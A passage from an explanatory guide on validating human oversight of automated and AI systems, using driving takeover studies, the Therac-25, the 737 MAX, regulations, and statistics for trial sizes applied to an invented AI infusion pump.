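The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) and a deceleration of 4 m/s², that is 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres. A car at this speed has to issue its takeover demand more than half a kilometre before a known event such as the end of the permitted road. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that it can reach a hard shoulder where there is one. Once stopped, the car may not move off again without manual input, a restriction the Cruise robotaxi did not have.

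### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the main review of the evidence, combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a non-driving task that needed their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, when alerted by sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. The review found no consistent effect of age.

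Its most useful result for a designer is that conditions with a long average takeover time also had a large standard deviation, so whatever slows the typical driver slows the slowest drivers by much more. An allowance based on the average plus a fixed extra second would therefore fail when drivers are most distracted.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. They asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph, sometimes while reading a magazine. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds without the magazine and 6.1 seconds with it. The slowest takeover took 25.7 seconds, by a driver who was not reading.

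Nothing on the simulated road forced these drivers to hurry, and the one who took 25.7 seconds could probably have acted sooner. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between how fast people can take over and how fast they choose to. However, in the simulator study *"Take Over!"* (Gold and colleagues, 2013), drivers given five seconds of warning instead of seven decided faster but generally drove worse afterwards.

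Most of these times also underestimate how long a complete handover takes. Researchers usually stop the clock when the driver first brakes, steers or switches the system off, but Merat's drivers were still unsteady half a minute later. And people in a simulator know that something is going to happen, unlike someone on their two-hundredth uneventful commute.

### Whether ten seconds is enough

Ten seconds is several times longer than the average driver needs to take over, but some drivers need more. The car would have stopped before the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took over, even from 130 km/h. A driver who has fallen asleep or lost consciousness may not respond at all.

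Regulation 157 allows for drivers who don't respond within ten seconds. The system must keep driving while it demands that the driver take over, and it must stop the car safely if nobody does. It must wait at least ten seconds before starting that stop, and the driver can still take control while the car is braking.

This is a good answer as long as the system still works. After a severe failure, the car may start to stop at once, and the regulation accepts that the system may no longer meet its requirements and need only "aim" at a safe transition to the driver. A quick human response would be most valuable then, but the driver may have had no warning. Even a successful stop can leave the car stationary in a live motorway lane. The manufacturer therefore has to make severe failures very rare, because it cannot rely on the ten seconds or the driver to deal with them.

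### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted rules that also cover cars with no driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions with a shared technical core. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members and Japan, and binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China.

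Neither Regulation 185 nor the global template was binding on manufacturers in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected entry into force in about a month, but the formal notice for Regulation 185 gives a later date. The United Nations (2026) issued the notice on 30 July, giving countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The global template has no effective date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it can't.

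The rules distinguish two kinds of automated driving feature. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), ADSF-1 needs a "fallback user" who takes over on request, while ADSF-2 works without one. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that cites the adopted text paragraph by paragraph, the fallback user must be inside the vehicle, correctly seated and able to take over, and must be touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off.

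Under the UN's definition, someone in a remote control room can't be the fallback user, even if they could drive the car from there. The engineering body SAE and a 2021 Chinese standard both recognise remote fallback users, although China's 2026 safety standard places the fallback user in the vehicle. Excluding remote users removes one way for a handover to fail, since a data link can fail at the same moment as the automation. Remote staff can still help in other ways, as long as the company has enough of them.

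If the fallback user is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition". In draft guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, this is expected to mean fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. The vehicle could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space. The rules specify when the vehicle must reach this condition, but the manufacturer decides how.

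With no fallback user, the vehicle has to manage this every time. SAE objected to draft wording in the guidance that set different standards for the two kinds of feature. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's correction, under which both kinds aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules when they leave the conditions they were designed for.

Human authority changes more than the fallback does. Under Regulation 157, the driver can normally override the system at any time. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm summary of the draft 2026 rules, lists disabling the manual controls while the system drives as an example of protection against misuse. This makes sense for a robotaxi, whose passenger may be drunk or a child, but somebody else must then hold final authority. EU rules for fully automated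 vehicles offer one model in which, according to the glossary, an on-board operator can switch the system off or request a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, but cannot steer. The operator can reject and stop what the AI does but has no manual fallback, so the vehicle's own stopping function has to be extremely reliable.

The chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the new rules also depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass or fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, complained that the draft required a fallback user to be "awake" and "correctly seated" without clearly defining either term. It made the same complaint about the general standard that the system drive at least as well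 as a "competent and careful human driver".

The industry is right about the definitions, though it has an interest in requirements that are easy to certify. Two manufacturers could choose very different tests for "awake", and the one with the weaker test would hand over to more sleeping drivers. Regulation 157's test of two signs in 30 seconds is crude, but an inspector can check it. A manufacturer working under the new rules should set itself limits at least that definite. Some of the industry's other objections are weaker. It doubted, for example, whether a car should have to stay put after a collision until someone directs it to move, because help may be slow to arrive. The Cruise accident is a strong reason to keep that rule.

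### The Therac-25 and the "proceed" key

When a product asks a person to approve something, the person can respond quickly without exercising any judgement. The best-known case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

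The causes were in the machine. Its software had errors that could fire a very strong beam with the wrong equipment in place, and the manufacturer had removed the independent hardware safeguards that blocked such a beam in earlier models. That left only the operators to prevent harm, and the design of the error messages kept them from doing so.

When the machine detected a problem, it often just paused and displayed the word "malfunction" with a number. The operator's manual didn't explain the numbers. The operator could continue by pressing a single key, P for "proceed", up to five times before the machine required a full restart. Pauses were routine, and most had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 on some days. One of the operators involved in an accident said she had become insensitive to them, and she had been taught that the machine had so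 many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P four times, and each time the machine stopped again with the same message, while the patient received a huge overdose. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received only a small fraction of the treatment. He had in fact received a dose about a hundred times too large. The operator pressed P, and the beam hit him again as he was trying to get up from the table. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so the false reading was the operator's only information.

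Pressing P was reasonable given what the operators knew. They had seen hundreds of harmless pauses, the screen showed an underdose, and nothing distinguished this pause from the others. Warning them to be more careful would have changed little. Taking the key away wouldn't have prevented the first overdose in Tyler, but it could have prevented the second.

### Rules for approval prompts

The first rule is to make prompts rare. In an invented example, the pump prompts the nurse to approve every moderate dose increase. This produces 40 prompts a shift, and one in 400 is for a wrong increase, so the nurse sees a wrong one about every ten shifts, after approving 399 good ones. The maker then limits prompts to large increases made while the pressure isn't responding, which leaves two a shift. If this filter still catches the same wrong doses, one prompt in 20 is now for a wrong increase, and the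 nurse has a reason to read each one. The maker has to check that the filter does still catch them, because one that removes harmful cases along with harmless ones would reduce interruptions without helping the nurse stop wrong doses.

Prompts should also be specific. Operators could not tell from "Malfunction 54" what had gone wrong, and the same key dismissed every message. The pump's prompt should name the action, the amount and the reason, such as "Raise dose from 8 to 12? Pressure has not responded to the last three increases." Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and the buttons should be labelled "Raise to 12" and "Keep at 8", because people can easily press "OK" or "Cancel" without reading the prompt.

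A prompt is informative if it helps the nurse find out whether the AI is wrong. In this case it could add "Check for bleeding" and show urine output or another measurement that the controller doesn't use. If the pump can't determine how much drug the patient has received, it should display "dose unknown". The Therac-25's "no dose" message was worse than a blank screen because it gave the operator a reason to continue.

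Repeated approvals also need a limit. If the nurse approves an increase and the same prompt returns within a few minutes, the pump shouldn't accept the same answer again. It could hold the dose and require the nurse to examine the patient or call a colleague before the AI can raise it further. The Therac-25 allowed five attempts, but the second was already good evidence that the operator needed help.

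## Writing validation criteria before testing

The pump's design now depends on several untested figures. The risk estimate is based on the monitor missing only 1 fault in 100, and the handover relies on the safe state lasting 900 seconds. Validation criteria turn these assumptions into tests that the pump can pass or fail.

The maker should write the criteria before testing, because once the results are in, it is easy to find reasons why they were good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that, in hindsight, a maker could justify any form of oversight as the "best possible" option. Validation criteria are for trials with real users, which the paper compares with checklist audits. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone can use it in time. A trial can show whether people can, though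 it costs more and needs staff who know how to run such studies.

### The six parts of a criterion

"The nurse can intervene at any time" is a typical safety requirement, but no test could show that a pump fails it. University of York's *Validation of safety requirements*, which uses an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care as its example, includes similar requirements, such as that clinicians "need to be allowed to remain in charge" and that the system "shall avoid alert fatigue or overload". York suggests collecting such requirements from clinicians and then asking for their feedback on a prototype, though not as the only method. Interviews are good for finding out what matters to the pump's users, but a nurse who feels in control of a prototype may still respond too slowly at night.

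To make the requirement testable, the maker has to specify six things:

| Part | What the maker specifies | The nurse's takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What goes wrong | The pressure sensor fails while the AI controls the dose |
| Required response | What has to happen | The nurse turns off automatic control and sets a dose within a range that specialists fixed beforehand |
| Limit | How fast, how much or how often | Within 450 seconds of the first alarm |
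| Conditions | Where and when | Night staffing, with the nurse starting at another patient's bedside |
| Population | Who or what the result applies to | All trained nurses on the rota, including temporary staff |
| Confidence | How sure the result must be | 95% confidence that at least 95% of these nurses succeed |

"At any time" covers many events, so the maker needs a separate criterion for each important one. A nurse may cope well with a failed sensor but not with a frozen screen.

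The limit is 450 seconds, half of the 900 available, which keeps the minimum ratio of 2. The trial conditions affect how hard the limit is to meet. The night nurse needs about 260 seconds, but a four-minute sterile procedure would bring the total to 500, which fails the criterion even though 400 seconds would remain before harm. The maker could include the procedure in the trial, or leave it out because the factor of 2 already allows for delays. Either choice is defensible if the maker records it before the first trial.

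### Four criteria for the pump

With invented limits, the pump's main criteria might be:

| Event | Required response and limit | Conditions and population | Evidence needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer makes a sensor freeze, drop out or read falsely | The monitor starts the hold before the pressure leaves its safe range, for at least 99% of faults | Simulated patients, with faults drawn at random from a list | 299 faults, none missed |
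| A sensor fails and the alarm sounds | At least 95% of nurses take over within 450 seconds | Night staffing, nurses from the rota | 59 nurses, all successful |
| The pump holds the last verified dose | The pressure stays in range for 900 seconds in at least 99% of patients | Simulated patients like those on the ward, except those who are bleeding | 299 patients, all in range |
| Nothing is wrong | Fewer than one false fallback per 1,000 operating hours | Ordinary use on several wards | 2,996 hours with no false fallback |

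The 99% in the first row comes from the risk estimate. The third criterion excludes bleeding patients because nobody knows how long a held dose is safe for them. The maker has to state that exclusion so that readers of the test report don't assume the 900 seconds apply to everyone, and it has to deal with bleeding in another way.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A test can also mislead by leaving out part of the event. MCAS, the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, acted when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS acting by mistake.

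Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the horizontal tail surface, or stabiliser, as MCAS would. The pilots could see a control wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem readily, act at once to relieve the forces on the column, and follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

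The simulator tests reproduced the effect of the failure but not its cause. In both accidents, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off several warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts reported that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these warnings.

Three airline crews faced the real failure, and NTSB found that each responded differently:

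- On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the accident, the crew switched off the electric motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. They landed safely.
- The next crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes with the switches on the control column. They didn't fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed.
- The Ethiopian Airlines crew appear to have switched off the motor, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

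None of the crews immediately carried out the procedure that Boeing had assumed they would. The NTSB based its account on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that design, training and experience also affect how pilots respond. A better simulator test would have shown Boeing how pilots coped with all the warnings at once before the company settled on a hazard rating, though it might not have prevented the accidents.

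The industry's assumptions about how quickly pilots respond were no better supported. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a review by an association of aircraft manufacturers, summarises an international panel of aviation authorities' finding that manufacturers seemed to assume a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. That figure came from instructions for test flights, which allow one second to recognise a fault and up to three to react. The panel found no studies to support these times and cited several in which pilots took many seconds or even minutes. Airline pilots on routine flights don't expect a fault as test pilots do, or know which one is coming.

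Engineers should therefore test the nurse's takeover from the pump by causing the actual fault, which means disconnecting the pressure line. If they order the pump to cut the dose instead, the nurse hears one alarm. A disconnected line could also set off the bedside monitor, and the nurse would have to work out that the two alarms had the same cause.

### What the FAA has required since

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including reassessing the MAX and other airliners taking every likely alert into account, developing sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and requiring equipment that helps crews see which action is most urgent.

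The most definite changes are to the MAX itself. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists two additions that Congress required, an extra system for checking the angle sensors and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. The deadlines depended on when the FAA approved the largest model, the MAX 10, which it did on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that newly certificated aircraft must therefore have both additions from October 2027, and the existing fleet by October 2029. The FAA also required updates to the smaller MAX 7's flight-control software and crew alerts before approving that model in August (FAA, 2026).

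Congress also set broader requirements in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. A new airliner needs an alerting system that helps the crew decide what to do first, unless its maker applied for approval before 27 December 2020. Another provision requires makers to use realistic pilot response times, based on "test data, analysis, or other technical validation methods". This is the closest US aviation law comes to requiring a validation criterion for people, but it takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review, and a maker could satisfy the wording with analysis alone.

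FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a binding rule, deals mainly with hidden equipment failures. The NTSB recommendations it lists as addressed do not include the seven from 2019. The guidance issued with it, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, is only advisory but is more useful on this point. It says makers should consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and should not rely on the crew in place of sound design. It also says they should justify their assumptions, and add a safety margin where they can't validate an important one.

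FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* reports that the agency now looks more closely at manufacturers' assumptions about response times. Since late 2021, the agency has also included airline pilots of varying experience in the evaluations that help set training requirements. Better guidance might not have been enough, since FAA (2013) had already advised manufacturers to evaluate alerts "in isolation and combination".

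### How many trials are enough

Suppose the monitor catches a fraction p of faults, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it catches all of n faults is pⁿ. The maker wants a monitor that falls short of the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of passing, so:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

For p = 0.99, that is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, so the maker needs 299 faults with no miss. For the nurses, p = 0.95 gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 people.

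A rule that allows no failures is hard on good products. A monitor that really catches 99.9% of faults still has about a one in four chance of missing at least one of 299. The maker can allow one failure if it runs more trials. The chance of passing then includes every way of failing exactly once, so n must satisfy:

pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For 99%, the smallest such n is 473. The same method gives the rest of this table:

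| Failures allowed | Faults needed to show 99% | Chance that a 99.9% monitor passes | Nurses needed to show 95% | Chance of passing if 99% of nurses can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 124 | 87% |

The maker has to choose a row before testing. If it plans for 299 trials, sees one miss and then adds 174 more to reach 473, a monitor that catches exactly 99% gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

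Passing a small trial doesn't rule out a high failure rate. If fifteen nurses take part and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, because at that rate all fifteen would succeed about 5% of the time (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). Similarly, a result of exactly 95 successes in 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 10%, so meeting a criterion of 95 out of 100 doesn't demonstrate a 95% success rate.

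The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the population. Six nurses who each take part ten times do not provide 60 independent trials, since one who misunderstands the screen may fail all ten times and the others get better with practice. If only 30 of the 299 seeded faults are false readings, the monitor could catch all 30 and still miss nearly 10% of such faults in use. A maker worried about false readings should set a separate criterion for them.

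The maker could easily simulate 30,000 patients instead of 299. This would make the result more precise for simulated patients, but it would not show that they respond to norepinephrine as real patients do. The maker has to check that separately.

For false fallbacks, the maker counts hours instead of trials. If the true rate is one per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−T/1,000), which falls to 5% at 2,996 hours. Ten pumps in constant use would reach that total in about twelve and a half days. A pump with a true rate of one per 3,000 hours would have only a 37% chance of running 2,996 hours without a false fallback. Allowing up to five false fallbacks in about 10,500 hours would raise that pump's chance of passing to 86%, but ten pumps would need about 44 days to complete the test.

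### What false alarms cost

At one false fallback per 100 operating hours, a pump in constant use would have about 88 false fallbacks in a year of 8,760 hours, against 0.5 real faults, so fewer than 1 alarm in 170 would be real. The rate sounds rare because the pump makes 12,000 dose decisions in 100 hours, and the monitor would be wrong about only one of them.

On a ward with ten pumps, nurses would answer more than two false alarms a day and see a real fault about once every ten weeks. They could start to ignore the alarm, as the Therac-25's operators ignored its pauses.

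The maker can reduce false alarms by changing the monitor's threshold. Suppose most of them occur because the pump's two pressure sensors never agree exactly. The maker tries four settings for how large a difference triggers the hold, again with invented results:

| Difference that triggers the hold | Faults caught | False fallbacks per pump per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
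| 5 mmHg | 99.95% | 350 | 1 in 700 |
| 10 mmHg | 99.9% | 88 | 1 in 176 |
| 15 mmHg | 99.8% | 9 | 1 in 19 |
| 20 mmHg | 97% | 2 | 1 in 5 |

An engineer who looked only at faults caught would choose 5 mmHg. The 20 mmHg setting has the fewest false alarms but fails the 99% criterion. The choice is between 10 and 15 mmHg, and it depends on the nurses.

Suppose nurses respond in time to 90% of real alarms at 10 mmHg. Of the 0.5 faults a year, the monitor misses 0.0005 and the nurses fail to deal with another 0.05. At 15 mmHg, the monitor misses twice as many, 0.001 a year. But if nurses respond in time to 95% of real alarms because most of the false ones are gone, they fail to deal with only 0.025. The total falls by almost half, from about 0.050 to 0.026 a year. The second nurse and the emergency team might still catch these cases.

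If the nurses respond no better at 15 mmHg, the higher threshold makes the pump slightly less safe. The maker therefore has to measure how nurses respond after weeks of working with each false-alarm rate, which an afternoon in a simulator won't show. If the result is uncertain, 15 mmHg is still the better choice here, because the possible loss is about 0.0005 faults a year and the possible gain is fifty times larger.

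The same version of the pump has to meet all four criteria. A maker that passes the detection test with an alarm threshold of 10 mmHg and then raises the threshold to 15 mmHg to meet the false-alarm limit has to repeat the detection test.

The FAA likewise asks for monitoring that catches as many failures as possible with few false indications, and tells makers to assess nuisance alerts. People need a way to silence the false alarms that remain. The shaking control column on the 737 MAX was a false warning, and on the flight before the Lion Air accident it continued until landing. Congress's requirement for a way to shut off such warnings is a sensible model for the pump, as long as silencing one alarm doesn't silence the next.

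### Choosing the limit

The 450-second limit is based on how quickly a patient deteriorates. No medical fact determines whether 95% or 99% of nurses should meet it, and the AI Act leaves that choice to the maker. Makers usually justify a limit by comparing the product with a careful human, by setting an absolute risk target, or by showing that the product is no worse than current practice.

The UN's new driving rules set the standard of a careful human. The public can readily understand this standard but, as carmakers complained, it is hard to define. A manufacturer that chooses a slow driver as its model gets an easy test. An overall comparison can also hide the cases where the machine is worse. The pump's AI would keep the pressure in range better than any nurse, but it would miss bleeding that a nurse might notice. The maker should therefore compare the machine with a human separately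 for each hazard.

An absolute target avoids the question of which human to compare the system with. The FAA expects a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing this directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers divide the target into parts. If a hidden failure is present no more than a thousandth of the time, and a second, independent failure occurs at most once in a million hours, the two together meet the target.

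The pump's risk estimate works the same way, so 299 trials of the monitor are useful even though they can't demonstrate the total risk. But human error is hard to include in such a calculation. The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, whereas process industries assume a person fails at least one time in ten. The FAA's caution is justified, but the risk estimate for a pump that relies on a nurse needs some figure for the nurse's errors. A failure rate measured with 59 or more nurses is better than a conventional one, provided the maker treats it as valid only for the conditions tested.

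Requiring a pump to be **no worse than current practice** seems the least a hospital could ask, but current practice may be poor. The criterion is also hard to test, because harm is rare and comparisons need many patients. Suppose 1% of patients suffer serious harm under manual dosing, and the maker wants to rule out an increase of more than half a percentage point. The standard formula gives about 4,900 patients in each group for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success if the pump is equally safe. The six closed-loop trials mentioned earlier had 215 patients in total, far too few to show whether serious harm had become slightly more common.

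None of these standards requires a maker to keep improving a product that already passes. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act's requirement that remaining risk be "acceptable" as a duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. Makers would have to keep reducing risk until the cost of a further reduction was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This interpretation may be too lenient, since Article 9 requires makers to reduce risk by design as far as is "technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost there. Under either interpretation, the pump would need the separate battery described earlier, even if it had met the maker's target without one.

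For the pump, the maker could reasonably use current practice as the minimum standard for common problems such as low pressure, and set an absolute target for rare and deadly ones. It should then adopt any further safeguard that is clearly worth its cost, and record which standard it used for each limit so that a hospital or regulator can dispute the choice.

### Situations nobody thought to test

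The 299 seeded faults come from a list, so passing the test doesn't show that the monitor catches faults that aren't on it. If one real fault in ten is of an unlisted kind, and the monitor catches 99% of listed faults but only half of unlisted ones, its overall detection rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. It would miss about six faults in 100 instead of one, and more trials from the same list would not reveal this.

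The maker can make the list less dependent on its own designers' imagination by asking nurses, repair technicians and engineers from outside the project to add faults. The monitor's designers shouldn't see these additions before the test. The maker can also estimate how much is still missing with the Good–Turing method, which divides the number of fault types seen exactly once by the total number of recorded faults. If 40 recorded faults include four types that have each occurred only once, the chance that the next fault will be of a new type is about 4/40, or 10%. The estimate assumes that future faults will arise in the same way as past ones, so it is unreliable after a major software change.

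Regulators address the remaining uncertainty by supplementing pre-release tests with other safeguards. The UN's template for automated driving, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use, as well as virtual, track and road testing. The FAA advises makers of novel systems to build in extra margin at first, and accepts that service data may later justify reducing it. The University of York recommends introducing clinical AI gradually, starting in low-risk areas.

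For the pump, that could mean starting with stable patients and a nurse close by, under tighter limits on how far the AI may change the dose. Those limits are valuable because a dose cap stops a tenfold overdose whether it comes from a sensor fault, a software error or a cause nobody foresaw.

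## Testing people and product together

Only one of the pump's four criteria measures what a nurse does, and it is the hardest to test. If the maker tests the AI and the nurses separately and multiplies the results, it may underestimate how often wrong doses get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the dose increases the AI proposes are wrong, and that nurses who judge the same cases without the AI recognise 90% of the wrong doses. Multiplying the 2% by the 10% that nurses miss gives an estimate that 0.2% of the proposed increases are wrong and get through. But nurses who work with the AI every day may stop looking closely because it is usually right. If they recognise only 60% of the wrong doses, the figure is 0.8%.

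People behave differently when a machine is doing the work. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers responded to hazards significantly later, and with less time left before a collision, when supervising an automated car than when driving it themselves. A test of their manual driving would have overstated how well they respond to hazards when supervising.

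Testing only the AI is just as misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps) whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have considered them equal, although one needed about a third more human review. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *AI Guardrails for Human Use* recommends that developers test the joint human-AI system and measure how the AI affects people's performance.

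### FDA human factors validation

Medical device makers already test people and product together in what FDA calls human factors validation. The current guidance is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), which revises a text from 2016. According to the consultancy report Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision mainly updated definitions and left the expectations for validation testing unchanged. In the 2016 text, FDA describes the work roughly as follows:

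1. The maker lists the critical tasks, meaning those in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and defines success for each one before the test. A rare task belongs on the list if the harm is bad enough.
2. It removes as many hazards as it can through design. The test then uses the final screen, controls and instructions.
3. It recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Its own employees normally can't take part.
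4. It trains them as a hospital would and then lets some time pass, from an hour to several days, because people forget.
5. Participants use the device in realistic conditions, such as dim light, competing alarms and other work to do. Nobody helps them or asks them to think aloud.
6. Observers record every use error and every "close call", in which someone makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm.
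7. Interviewers ask each participant what happened. The maker traces the root causes, changes the design where necessary and tests the changed parts again.

For the pump, the critical tasks include turning off automatic control and setting a dose by hand. Recognising that the AI is wrong should also be a critical task, since FDA's closed-loop guidance lists automation bias as a hazard. Regular intensive-care nurses and temporary staff who rarely work in intensive care could count as two groups, which would mean at least 30 participants.

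The search for root causes is the most useful part of the method. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. In another, a user switches an alarm off permanently while trying to pause it. More careful users wouldn't solve either problem for long. FDA doesn't let a maker respond to a failed critical task by promising extra training or clearer instructions unless the maker has data showing that they work.

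FDA's minimum of 15 participants comes largely from a 2003 software test with 60 people, in which samples of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems and never less than 90%. FDA says that no formula gives the right number for a particular device. It describes validation testing as mainly qualitative, and not intended to measure how often an error occurs or to meet numerical criteria.

FDA's test with fifteen nurses can reveal a confusing button, but it is too small to show that the pump meets its takeover criterion, which requires at least 95% of nurses to succeed within 450 seconds. The maker should run FDA's test first, fix the problems it finds, and then run the larger trial with 59 nurses.

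### Validating a nuclear control room

The nuclear industry's equivalent is integrated system validation, which tests whether a plant's equipment, software and staff together meet its performance requirements. OECD-NEA (2021), a paper from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, reports that five specialists ranked this kind of validation first among 11 topics for importance to regulators and urgency of better guidance. The method is in NUREG-0711, which US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to review how a plant's control room is designed for people.

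Testing starts with the choice of scenarios, which must include failed displays, automatic systems that the crew must monitor, and protective actions that the crew must start by hand. Some scenarios should strain the crew, for example with a burst of signals after a long quiet period or work on a night shift. Others should deliberately provoke mistakes to see whether the crew can recover. The plant must not fill the test with textbook accidents or scenarios expected to go well.

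The crews then work through the scenarios in a simulator that closely reproduces the control room, including background noise, delays in the data and controls that the scenario doesn't need. The participants are licensed operators, and the tests cover staffing levels from the minimum to the maximum. The NRC excludes designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen because they perform well.

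Each measure is either pass/fail or diagnostic. For the pump, the time until the nurse sets a suitable dose would be pass/fail. The first thing the nurse checked would be diagnostic, because it helps explain a slow response but isn't grounds for failing the pump.

To guard against bias, testers give every crew the same briefing, vary the order of the scenarios, and are trained in how a gesture or hint can influence people. They first do a pilot run with people who won't take part in the real test, to find problems in the procedure. After the real test, someone other than the original analysts checks the results. The plant allows a margin because real performance may vary more than test performance, and it must resolve every failed pass/fail measure before it accepts the design.

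The NRC also expects the plant to record what the simulator test left out, such as pressure to keep producing electricity. A simulated ward similarly has no relatives asking questions and no paperwork due by the end of the shift.

This method suits the pump's takeover criterion better than FDA's method because it calls for limits that a design can fail to meet. FDA's interviews are better for finding out why people failed. The maker can combine the two methods by interviewing the 59 nurses after the timed trial.

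### Checklists and experiments

The EU's AI Act requires neither method, so a maker could try to show compliance with Article 14 much more cheaply. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare checklists with experiments. Besides the stop button, a checklist might cover whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI and has had adequate training. In an experiment, people would oversee the system for a set time while researchers measured whether they noticed errors, intervened when necessary and overrode the outputs that needed overriding.

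| | Checklist | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | That a measure exists | Whether the measure works in the conditions tested |
| Cost | Low, and familiar to auditors | High, and requires specialists in studying people |
| Main weakness | Could grow without end and still miss what matters | May not apply to another workplace or a later version |
| When to repeat it | Unsettled | Unsettled |

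They suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear result. For the pump this would be too lenient, because even a stop button buried in menus would get a clear yes and so wouldn't trigger an experiment. A better rule is to run an experiment for every task in which the overseer's failure could seriously hurt someone, and use checklists for the rest. After a minor software update, a checklist could confirm that the alarms, screen and dose limits are the same as before. If any of them has changed, the maker should repeat the relevant experiment.

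### Seeding errors

A trial of human oversight needs errors for people to find, and waiting for the AI to make them takes too long. The pump's controller, for example, develops a dangerous fault only once in two years. Testers therefore seed the trial with errors for which they know the correct answers. Seeding also lets them count the errors that everyone missed, which they could not do otherwise.

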